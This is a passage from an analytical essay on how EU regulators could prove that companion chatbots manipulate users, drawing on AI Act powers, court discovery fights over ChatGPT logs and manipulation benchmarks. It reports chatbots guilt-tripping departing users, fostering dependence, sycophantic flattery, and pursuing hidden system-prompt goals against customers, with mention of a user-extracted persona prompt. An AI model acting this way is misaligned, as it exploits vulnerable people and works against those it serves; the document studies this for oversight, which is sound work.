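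The authority in Lisbon can demand documents, inspect premises and test the app under a cover identity, but only the AI Office has express powers to order explanations and data retention. The Lisbon authority also has trouble obtaining the American developer's files. Article 75(3) lets a national authority ask the AI Office to obtain information about the underlying model, but only when investigating a high-risk system.

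### Evidence that has to stay within the AI Act

Under Article 75a(8), the AI Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. Suppose its investigators find an email in which a manager admits that the warning about lost histories is false and that it sells subscriptions. The email would be nearly enough to prove a case under EU consumer law, but the AI Office could not give it to a consumer authority as evidence for that case, or to a bereaved family's lawyer. The consumer authority would have to obtain the email again with its own powers.

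Such a rule is reasonable because companies would otherwise have to treat every answer to one regulator as an answer to all of them. But it need not make the information useless to the consumer authority. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the EU Court held that national authorities could not use information from the Commission's competition files as evidence, but did not have to suffer "acute amnesia" about it and could treat it as a reason to open their own investigation. The Court might read Article 75a(8) the same way. The AI Office also has to publish its final decisions, so a consumer authority would know what to ask for.

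### Looking inside the general-purpose model

A separate set of powers covers the model underneath a chatbot. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the documents it has requested do not settle whether the provider is meeting its obligations, or to investigate systemic risks from the most advanced models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, lists what evaluators can request, which goes well beyond what Article 75a mentions.

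| | Investigating a chatbot (Articles 75a–75d) | Evaluating a model (Article 92) |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI Office examines | The finished AI system | The general-purpose model underneath |
| Technical access | "Access to, and explanations relating to" the system | Can include weights, source code, hosting infrastructure and everything the provider's employees can access |
| Provider's logging of the investigators | No specific rule | The Commission can have it switched off where necessary |
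| Highest fine | 7% of turnover for a breach of Article 5 | 3% of turnover, under Article 101 |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Evaluators can also inspect and change the model's internal state while they interact with it. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market on a provisional finding, before it opens proceedings. The provider has at least 21 days to answer any preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.

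When the Commission appoints outside evaluators, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but many of the people who understand these models best have recently worked for the companies that make them.

Switching off the provider's logging prevents the provider from reading the test questions and preparing the model for them, but it also leaves the provider without a record to check the results against. In *E.ON Energie*, the Court made an exception for companies that cannot prove their point because of the Commission's conduct, and a provider in this position would surely invoke it. Evaluators should therefore keep complete records and disclose them with the preliminary findings.

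Evaluating a model cannot by itself establish a breach of Article 5, because the ban concerns AI systems that people put on the market or use. A model on its own has no companion persona, no notes about a user's loneliness and no customers. Suppose evaluators find that a model guilt-trips users in 90% of farewells when instructed to be clingy. The Lisbon start-up may never have given that instruction, or its filters may catch nearly all of these replies. Even if the model guilt-trips users without any instruction, the regulator still has to prove distortion and significant harm. Fines under Article 101 are for other conduct, such as a model provider failing to meet its duties or refusing access.

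The results could still support a manipulation case. But a request for access must state its purpose, and a company that gave access to its model for a study of systemic risk would object if the AI Office then used the results to justify a much larger fine. It would be safer for the AI Office to treat the results as grounds for suspicion and gather the evidence again under Article 75a.

### What ChatGPT's designation adds

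On 31 August 2026 the European Commission made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA). This does not make ChatGPT subject to the DSA's rule on dark patterns, Article 25 in *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, which binds only online platforms. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine. Reddit and Roblox are platforms because their users spread content to the public.

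The designation may not fully cover the conversations most relevant to proving manipulation. OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly ChatGPT users in the EU, far above the threshold of 45 million. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that this figure counts people who use the search function, and many chats don't involve a web search. They think there is a case for treating the chat function, which would produce a goodnight message, as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the question is open.

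From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to minors and to users' mental well-being. It must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. If these duties extend to chat, OpenAI will have to put in writing what it knows about users who become emotionally dependent. If it described the problem in its risk assessment but proposed no remedy, that would be strong evidence that it tolerated the problem. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that OpenAI, which has announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe, must also cover advertising in its assessment and publish an archive of advertisements. An investigator who suspects hidden sponsorship could compare that archive with the chatbot's recommendations.

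### Proposals to shift the burden

Since the company holds most of the evidence, some reformers want it to prove more. EU consumer law already requires this in a small way. Under Article 12 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, courts and authorities can require a trader to back up a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader doesn't. Regulators could use this rule to deal quickly with the warning about the woman's history, which is a factual claim, but not with the guilt trip.

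The Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU law on dark patterns, addictive design and similar practices, might go further. In its 2026 work programme, the Commission planned to propose the act in the last quarter of the year. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act cannot help with any current case. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, has called for shifting the burden of proof to companies in digital markets. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, refers to a "Behavioural Design Impact Assessment" in its background paper on the act. Judging by the name, a company would have to examine how its design affects behaviour, and a regulator could then request the results.

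The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 is much closer to taking effect. It covers software, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People who seek compensation must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive gives them some help:

- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to produce.
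- It also presumes one if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that exists to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered.
- If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the link or both, once the claimant shows that what it is asked to presume is likely.

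The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as damage, but an unwanted subscription does not. A finding that a chatbot breached Article 5 might trigger the second presumption, if courts treat the ban as a safety requirement.

These rules do not apply to fines. In a footnote to its guidelines, the European Commission leaves the burden of proof in compensation claims to the directive and national law, and a regulator cannot use the presumptions in its own case. A mistaken presumption in a case about a fine punishes a company for something it may not have done, whereas in a compensation claim it makes the company pay for an injury that someone has suffered.

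The presumption of innocence still allows some presumptions against the accused. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights accepted them within reasonable limits, and EU competition law presumes that a company with more than half of a market is dominant unless it shows otherwise. But EU judges want a solid basis for such presumptions. In 2009 the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, partly over loyalty rebates to computer makers. Intel eventually won the case, as the Court of Justice of the European Union announced in *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment by the General Court* (2024). According to Vogel & Vogel's *Court of Justice brings Intel saga to a close*, the Court rejected the presumption that such rebates always restrict competition and required a detailed assessment of their effects. Regulators know far less about guilt-tripping chatbots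 than they did about rebates, so a presumption that these chatbots are manipulative may be harder to justify.

Fully reversing the burden of proof would not work either. No company can prove that its chatbot never manipulates anyone in a hundred million conversations, and the Lisbon start-up cannot explain a reward signal it has never seen.

A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. Once a regulator had used reliable tests to show that a chatbot uses guilt or false warnings mainly when users try to leave, the company would have to produce whatever data it has on how those messages affect people. If the company withheld or deleted the data, the court could assume the data were unfavourable to it. The regulator would still bear the legal burden of proof. *E.ON Energie* arguably allows much of this already.

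## Company records and conversation logs as evidence

A regulator that can demand a chatbot company's files still has to know which ones to ask for. Staff records, such as design documents and test results, are the best evidence of what the company wanted and knew, and conversation logs are the best evidence of what the chatbot did.

### Records of purpose and knowledge

In the goodbye case, the regulator would want at least these records:

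| Record | What it could show | The company's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, in every version | An instruction to discourage users from leaving | The instruction only asked for warmth |
| Reward definitions and instructions to raters | Training gave points for longer chats or for clingy replies | Long chats were a sign that people enjoyed the app |
| Launch metrics | A new version had to increase evening use before the company would release it | Every app measures use |
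| A/B tests | Sessions grew along with the guilt-tripping, and the company kept that version | The versions also differed in other ways |
| Testers' warnings | Someone called the goodbyes manipulative before launch | That was one opinion among many |
| Complaints and incident reports | The date on which the company learned of harm | The complaints were few and showed no pattern |
| Risk reports to the AI Office | What the model's developer had tested for and found | The report covers the model, not the app |

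The system prompt is the closest thing to a written order from the company to the chatbot. According to press reports in the summer of 2025, users extracted the prompt for Ani, a companion character from Elon Musk's company xAI. The prompt described a "codependent" relationship with the user and included an instruction to be "extremely jealous". If investigators found such a prompt in a company's own files, the company could hardly blame training for the character's jealousy. It could still argue that users had knowingly chosen a jealous fictional character. A prompt extracted by users is weaker evidence than the company's copy, because models asked for their instructions sometimes generate false ones.

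Old versions of a prompt can reveal more than the current one. If somebody deleted the line "don't let the user be the first to leave" a week after complaints began, the edit suggests that the company understood the line's effect. Software teams usually record who made each change, when, and why, so the regulator should ask for that history too.

A company's general rules for its chatbots can also be evidence. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules on what its chatbots could say, which permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages on children erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Rules like these show that the company accepted the conduct, because staff wrote them and managers approved them, but they don't show that anyone wanted it, because they permit replies without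 instructing the chatbot to produce them.

Lawsuits can bring out franker material. In an internal message unsealed in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from products that were "largely substitutive" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*). The judge also ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal. These records don't concern manipulation, but they suggest that executives at AI companies still write down what they think their products do to other people.

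Some warnings come from software, and perhaps no person reads them. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content. Even if that is true, a court might hesitate to say the company knew about the messages unless someone there had seen the flags, so a regulator should ask where the flags were sent. If managers looked at a weekly chart that included them, they knew about the pattern even if they had never heard of Adam.

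### What OpenAI knew about the flattering GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best public example of such records, because the company published its own account a week after the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Before launch, the company had the following information:

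- Its automated evaluations of behaviour mostly looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy.
- In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Such tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
- Some expert testers had doubts about the model, including its tone and style, but according to OpenAI nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing.
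- Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch checks.

OpenAI then chose to go by the numbers rather than the testers' impressions. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

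This does not seem to prove a manipulative purpose, since nothing in the account suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the model to flatter people into bad decisions. The thumbs-up signal shows that training rewarded approval, which is some evidence of what the model learned to aim at, but people also approve of correct answers. In its first statement, reproduced on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which is an admission of poor judgement but not of a manipulative purpose.

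The evidence of what OpenAI knew is stronger, though it depends on the date. On 24 April OpenAI knew about sycophancy in general and had a vague warning about this model. That easily shows that the problem was foreseeable, and perhaps that OpenAI was reckless. By the Sunday night it knew what the model was doing, but it acted within hours, so it is hard to argue that it tolerated the behaviour. The same records would support that argument far better if OpenAI had left the update running for three months because people kept coming back.

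A company's account of its own mistake is also incomplete. In November 2025 The New York Times reported, based partly on interviews with employees, that users in the trial had been more likely to return to the new version daily. It also reported that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had set up a Slack channel before the launch to discuss sycophancy. This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's statement that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged the problem. The newspaper is suing OpenAI, so a regulator should ask for the Slack channel, the A/B results and the notes from the launch decision rather than rely on the newspaper's report alone.

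If the newspaper is right, the case that OpenAI knowingly tolerated the flattery before launch becomes quite good, because the company received a specific warning, measured a benefit and decided to go ahead. That would still not show that OpenAI chose the model because it flattered people. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, so users may have come back daily for other reasons.

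After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch and to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch. If it keeps that promise, every later launch will leave a record of who approved the behaviour and what evidence they had. OpenAI will also find it harder to justify ignoring another vague warning.

If regulators use such accounts against the companies that publish them, the companies' lawyers will advise against publishing the next one. Regulators could reduce this deterrent by treating quick disclosure as a reason for a lower fine.

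### Risk reports under the Code of Practice

The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each such model around the time of its release, describing the risks they found and their safeguards.

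A report that a model's safeguards weakened in long emotional conversations would prove that its developer knew of the problem by the date of the report. The absence of such a finding would prove much less, because the code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A developer could test for election propaganda, report the results honestly and never check how its model responds when a lonely user says goodnight. The Lisbon start-up would not write such a report, because it only rents its model.

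The code's incident reports may be more useful. Signatories must report to the AI Office within 10 days of learning that their model was involved in a death, or within 15 days for serious harm to someone's mental or physical health. After the first such report, a developer could no longer deny knowing about the problem.

### What a usable log contains

The woman in the goodbye case could give the regulator a screenshot, but a screenshot is easy to fake and leaves out most of what produced the reply. A log that could support a finding against the company needs to contain more:

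1. **The full exchange**, including replies that the user regenerated or edited. "I'll be lonely without you" reads differently if she had asked the chatbot to play a jealous lover.
2. **The exact model version.** A product name is not enough, since OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in its first year.
3. **The system prompt at that moment.** When OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt on a Sunday night, conversations before and after the change came from the same model under different instructions.
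4. **The memory state.** Without it, nobody can tell whether the chatbot was using her bereavement.
5. **The settings**, such as the persona, any filters, the amount of randomness in the replies and the A/B test group she was in.
6. **Proof that nobody altered the record.**

To show that its logs haven't been altered, a company can use a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string. If the company deposits a hash of each day's logs with an outside party, it can't quietly edit the logs a year later. A hash made after the investigation began shows only that nobody has changed the file since the hash was made.

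The regulator can also compare the company's log with the woman's own copy. EU data protection law entitles her to a copy of the personal data the company holds about her, which should include her conversations. If the two differ, the regulator can also investigate the discrepancy.

Investigators also need to know what the fields in a log mean. OpenAI told the publishers in the copyright case that it did not have documentation explaining every field in its conversation logs, according to a motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026). A column marked "flag_2", for example, could record a safety warning or a billing error, and an investigator who guesses wrong may build a case on that mistake.

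### Deleted conversations

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but most companion chatbots are not high-risk systems. Data protection law, meanwhile, forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A companion app's provider could therefore delete conversations after 30 days and present this as good practice, and for most users it would be. Unless the AI Office orders the provider to retain its data, investigators looking into a complaint about something that happened in March may find that the relevant conversations have been deleted by May.

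Deletion can also skew the remaining logs, because people may be especially likely to delete conversations that embarrassed or upset them. Suppose an investigator selects 10,000 conversations in which the user said goodbye, finds that 1,000 have been deleted, and counts 90 among the other 9,000 in which the chatbot guilt-tripped the user. If none of the deleted conversations included a guilt trip, the true rate is 0.9%. If all of them did, it is 10.9%. Neither extreme is likely. Replacing the deleted conversations with 1,000 others would hide this uncertainty without reducing it.

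### The fight over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times case shows how hard it is to get logs even with a court's help. The newspaper sued OpenAI in December 2023, other publishers joined the litigation, and in 2024 they asked for conversations related to their articles. OpenAI (2025) said in a court brief that it compresses old conversations and moves them offline, where they can be searched only by limited data such as the date. It would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every mention of a newspaper.

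The two sides therefore negotiated over a sample. The publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations and later 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and left out temporary chats, deleted chats and business accounts.

In October 2025 OpenAI said it would search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. It argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the publishers' claims, and that people used ChatGPT to write intimate letters and ask about their finances and immigration status. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he considered three safeguards sufficient: the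 reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order limiting how the parties could use the material. He also held that conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles could matter to OpenAI's defence.

A regulator would have an even better argument for seeing the seemingly irrelevant conversations. To show that a chatbot uses guilt in 32% of farewells, the regulator also needs the 68% in which it doesn't. If the company chose the search terms, it would also control what counted as a farewell.

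Winning the order did not end the dispute. The News Plaintiffs' motion, which asks the court to penalise OpenAI, gives their version of what followed:

- OpenAI's first delivery, in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions, and Judge Wang called it "unusable". A more readable version arrived a week before the period for gathering evidence ended.
- OpenAI had deleted over a million of the selected conversations and lost another 731,402 to a processing error. It substituted others, which the publishers say made the sample less representative.
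- While it argued that preparing a sample would be slow and expensive, OpenAI already held 78 million conversations from which it had removed identifying details.

In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce those 78 million conversations and another 10 million, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. She also found that the company's witness on these matters was not properly prepared, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows the litigation.

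OpenAI calls the publishers' allegations "blatantly false" (World IP Review, *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*). In August it told the court that the publishers had mischaracterised events and routine practices (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on penalties by early December 2026. The main copyright questions were also undecided as of 2 November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

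OpenAI's expert reported 24 cases of word-for-word copying in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). With a count that low, a few dozen relevant conversations among those that OpenAI deleted or replaced could have changed the result considerably. Manipulation, such as a guilt trip, is also harder to detect than copying, because there is no original text for a computer to match it against.

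*News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the Times has spent more than $28 million on litigation against AI companies, including a separate suit against Perplexity. A national authority investigating a companion app will not have that much money, so it should settle the sample, the file format and the treatment of missing conversations in writing before the company extracts any logs.

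Privacy deserves more weight in a case about a companion app than in a copyright case, since users tell these apps about their marriages and illnesses. The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argues that someone can nearly always identify some of the people in an "anonymised" collection of this size. Heavier redaction helps, but it can destroy the evidence. The name of the woman's late husband can be removed without harm, but the note that he died in March is evidence that the chatbot had that information.

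The regulator could instead run its own software on the company's servers, take away only the counts, and have a few sworn officials read a small random sample. The publishers tried something similar with OpenAI's training data, in a locked-down environment in San Francisco. They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and later said that OpenAI engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. A regulator using this method should keep its own copies of its programs and results.

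### Measuring patterns across a million conversations

AI companies already use language models to analyse conversations on this scale. The most relevant study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, examined about 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a conversation leads someone to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways that do not fit their values.

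Software first filtered out conversations such as routine coding help. A Claude model then rated how strongly each remaining conversation could disempower the user, and the researchers checked the ratings against human labels. They used a privacy tool that groups and summarises conversations so staff don't have to read them one by one.

| Severe potential to distort | Rate | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
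|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 710 |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

In typical cases, Claude enthusiastically confirmed a far-fetched theory, or wrote a complete message to a partner that the user sent unchanged. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment higher than other conversations, so good ratings are poor evidence that a chatbot did not manipulate its users.

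Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm, not the rate of manipulation, and could seldom see what users did afterwards. Users often asked for the responses they got by telling Claude to decide for them. If Claude writes a breakup message because someone begged it to, it may serve that person badly without using any technique to influence them. The figures also cover only one company's consumer chatbot, and people probably go to companion apps in a different frame of mind.

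In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At the time it reported 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. Both percentages describe the same phenomenon, but the first is five times the second, so a company that wants to look good can report only the share of messages. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can alter the figures a lot.

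The companies chose the definitions, ran the software and decided what to publish, so neither study was an audit. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis without the logs. Still, both studies are good evidence that a company can measure these patterns, and they make it harder for Anthropic or OpenAI to say later that it did not know some users were becoming dependent.

### When most flagged conversations are innocent

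An LLM judge, a language model that labels another model's replies, can read a million conversations overnight, but when manipulation is rare, its false alarms can far outnumber the real cases it finds. If 0.1% of a companion app's million conversations contain manipulation, and the judge catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 900 manipulative conversations and 9,990 that contain no manipulation.

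| | Manipulative | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,890 flagged conversations, only 900, or about 8%, are manipulative. A regulator that reported all 10,890 as manipulation would overstate the number of cases about twelvefold, and the company's expert would point out the error at the hearing.

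A standard correction works backwards from the flagged rate. It uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of manipulative conversations it catches, and its specificity, the share of innocent ones it leaves alone:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the flagged rate is 1.089%, so the calculation is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, which matches the true rate of 0.1%.

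The correction is only as accurate as the two error rates used in it, and it is extremely sensitive to specificity. If the regulator believed that specificity was 99.1% when it was actually 99.0%, the formula would give a rate of 0.21%, more than double the true one. At 98.9%, the result would be slightly below zero, which is impossible. Testing the judge on 1,000 innocent conversations would estimate its specificity only to within about 0.6 percentage points, which is far too imprecise for this correction.

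People therefore have to read some of the conversations. If reviewers read a random 1,000 of the 10,890 flagged conversations, they should find about 83 that are manipulative, which implies between roughly 700 and 1,100 in the full set. They don't need to know the judge's specificity to make this estimate. The selection must be random, because an investigator who picks the most shocking examples can't estimate how many of the others are manipulative.

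They also need to read a random sample of the conversations that the judge cleared. If they read 3,000 and find no cases, up to about 0.1% of the cleared conversations could still be cases, so the judge might have missed nearly 1,000. The regulator could then safely claim at least 700 cases, but it could not set a tight upper limit.

Human reviewers disagree too. The clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Reviewers in a manipulation case should not know how the judge labelled a conversation, because they may defer to its label. Some of the judge's errors will follow a pattern that only a person is likely to notice, such as flagging replies that urge suicidal users to call a helpline.

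Flags are much more reliable when the regulator asks a narrower question. If the regulator examines only 10,000 farewells and the chatbot uses guilt in 32% of them, the same judge would correctly flag 2,880 and wrongly flag 68, so nearly 98% of the flagged conversations would actually contain guilt. An investigator who already suspects a particular trick at a particular moment should start there, and search the whole million conversations only to look for other techniques.

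### Users who stayed and users who left

Good logs can prove that the chatbot sent the goodnight message and sends similar ones to thousands of people. If the company had analysed the logs, they would also help prove what it knew. Logs cannot directly show what the woman would have done after a plain goodnight.

It is tempting to compare users who got a guilt trip with users who didn't. In an invented set of 10,000 farewells, 46% of the people who got one stayed for another hour, compared with 22% of the others. That looks like an effect of 24 percentage points. But suppose the model uses guilt mostly on lonely users, who tend to stay up chatting anyway:

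| | Farewells with guilt | Stayed | Plain farewells | Stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely users | 2,600 | 52% | 1,400 | 45% |
| Other users | 600 | 20% | 5,400 | 16% |
| Everyone | 3,200 | 46% | 6,800 | 22% |

The difference is only 7 points among lonely users and 4 among the others, so most of the 24-point difference came from which users received the guilt trips. The table also shows that the model sent guilt trips more often to lonely users. This supports the regulator's case that the manipulation was purposeful, but weakens the case that it distorted users' behavior.

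Sorting users by loneliness helps only if the logs record who is lonely, and they will not record differences such as who had an early meeting or whose sister was waiting for a call. The company's expert can always suggest another such difference, and the regulator will seldom be able to rule it out from the logs.

A sudden change of model avoids part of the problem, because the chatbot changes while the users stay the same. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o within about a day, so an investigator could have compared the same people's conversations on the Saturday before and the Wednesday after. But people use chatbots differently at weekends, and by Wednesday the flattery was in the news. A randomised A/B test of the guilt trips would give a much cleaner comparison.

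## Testing the chatbot itself

A regulator can test a companion app without waiting for the company's logs by opening accounts, sending a few thousand messages that say goodnight and recording the replies. This measures how often the chatbot produces manipulative cues under stated conditions, which is called its propensity. A manipulative cue is an identifiable tactic in a reply, such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency. Because no real user takes part, the test cannot show that the cues change anyone's decisions.

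### An audit of six companion apps

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports the audit closest to the goodbye case. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion chatbot, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, using new accounts or fresh conversations so that earlier chats could not affect the results. Two of the researchers labelled the replies.

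Of the 1,000 replies from Replika, Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, 374 contained some form of emotional manipulation. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the rate to 31%. The abstract calls the farewells "real", but they were sent by software.

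About 79 of the 374 replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, as did the reply to the woman in the goodbye case. Others were milder, such as "You're leaving already?", and a company would surely dispute whether those count as manipulative.

A regulator could follow much the same procedure:

1. Fix the version of the model and its settings, and record as many of the details in a usable log as possible. Leave the randomness of the replies as customers experience it.
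2. Write the scenarios before seeing any results, so that nobody can accuse the investigators of keeping only the ones that worked.
3. Run each scenario many times. A scripted user sends identical messages every time, but the script may stop making sense after an unexpected reply. A simulated user, played by another model, can adapt.
4. Label the replies against written criteria, without knowing which version of the app produced them. An LLM judge can do most of this if people check its errors.
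5. Compare the rate with a reference, such as an older version of the app or a similar product.

Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave politely. But its purpose and business model differ from those of the other apps, so comparing them cannot show why the others manipulate. On three of the apps, the researchers chatted with randomly chosen popular characters, and Character.AI could blame a clingy reply on the user who created the character.

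### DarkBench and the longer tests that followed

In March 2025 Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, published an early standard test for dark patterns in language models. It consists of 660 single messages, each of which tries to provoke one of six behaviours:

- brand bias, or favouring the developer's own products
- user retention, or fostering a false sense of friendship
- sycophancy
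- anthropomorphism, or posing as a person
- harmful generation, such as writing misinformation on request
- sneaking, or changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it.

Across 14 models, LLM judges found the behaviour in 48% of conversations on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 30%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest, 61%. Sneaking appeared in 79% of the relevant conversations, user retention in 77% and sycophancy in 13%.

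The 48% is not a rate of manipulation in the legal sense, because a model that writes misinformation for someone who asked for it has not manipulated that person. The messages were also meant to elicit bad behaviour, and the models are now obsolete. A test of first replies cannot show what a chatbot does when someone tries to leave after an hour. Kran and colleagues also could not test the private system prompts that companies add to their products.

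Newer tests use longer conversations. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) put 13 models through 1,000 four-turn conversations each and scored each of 15 kinds of manipulation from 0 to 10. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged more than 30 out of a possible 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower although it was one of the most capable models in the test, so a company can't plausibly argue that a capable model has to be manipulative.

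In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots in a setting closer to companionship. Their simulated users started with an ordinary request, such as help with homework, and grew steadily more attached to the chatbot during conversations of up to 12 turns. In a control version, the same users did not grow more attached. When the users treated the chatbot as a person, bonded with it and depended on it at the same time, six of eight models encouraged this significantly more than in the control version. The other two were Claude models. One Grok model told a user to "come to me first" because it was available "24/7, no appointments". However, a chatbot that accepts a user's affection isn't necessarily using a technique to produce it, so a high score on this test is better evidence of a risk of dependence than of manipulation.

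*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It covered ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, in 48,540 conversations of up to six turns. On twelve measures of behaviour that could build emotional dependence, such as expressing love or undermining the user's other relationships, the models avoided the behaviour in only 35% of conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 avoided it most often, in about 60%.

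The models avoided inviting the user to come back or carry on in only one of the 60 conversations that tested for this (1.7%). A failure rate this high may mean the definition is too broad. A polite offer of further help could count as an invitation to carry on, and regulators should not want to fine a company for that.

These three tests sent messages directly to the models through an API, a software interface. A companion app may run on a model its maker has adapted for role-play. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional support in Chinese and English, ranks role-play models near the bottom. A good score for a general-purpose model is therefore weak evidence that such an app isn't manipulative.

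### Changing one thing at a time

A rate of 32% shows that guilt trips are common, but not what purpose they serve. The three versions of the goodnight conversation differed only in what the user added to her farewell. An investigator can also vary other features one at a time, such as the system prompt or the chatbot's memory. Of all tests, these comparisons come closest to showing that a technique has a purpose.

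Jiang, Li and colleagues applied this method to customer service chatbots in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026). They first asked each model to choose between two options, such as a $420 refund and a $150 travel voucher, and kept only the cases where it clearly preferred one. They then added a line to the system prompt telling the model to get the customer to choose the other option. Nine open models pushed that option in 13.9% of replies without the instruction and 54.1% with it. The Gemini models did so in about 90% of replies when instructed, while GPT-6.1 Sol almost never did.

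They also changed one sentence in the customer's message. Some customers wrote that money was extremely tight, while others wrote that it was not an issue. The researchers counted how often the reply used that statement to push the option, then compared two differences:

targeting = (vulnerable, with goal − vulnerable, no goal) − (control, with goal − control, no goal)

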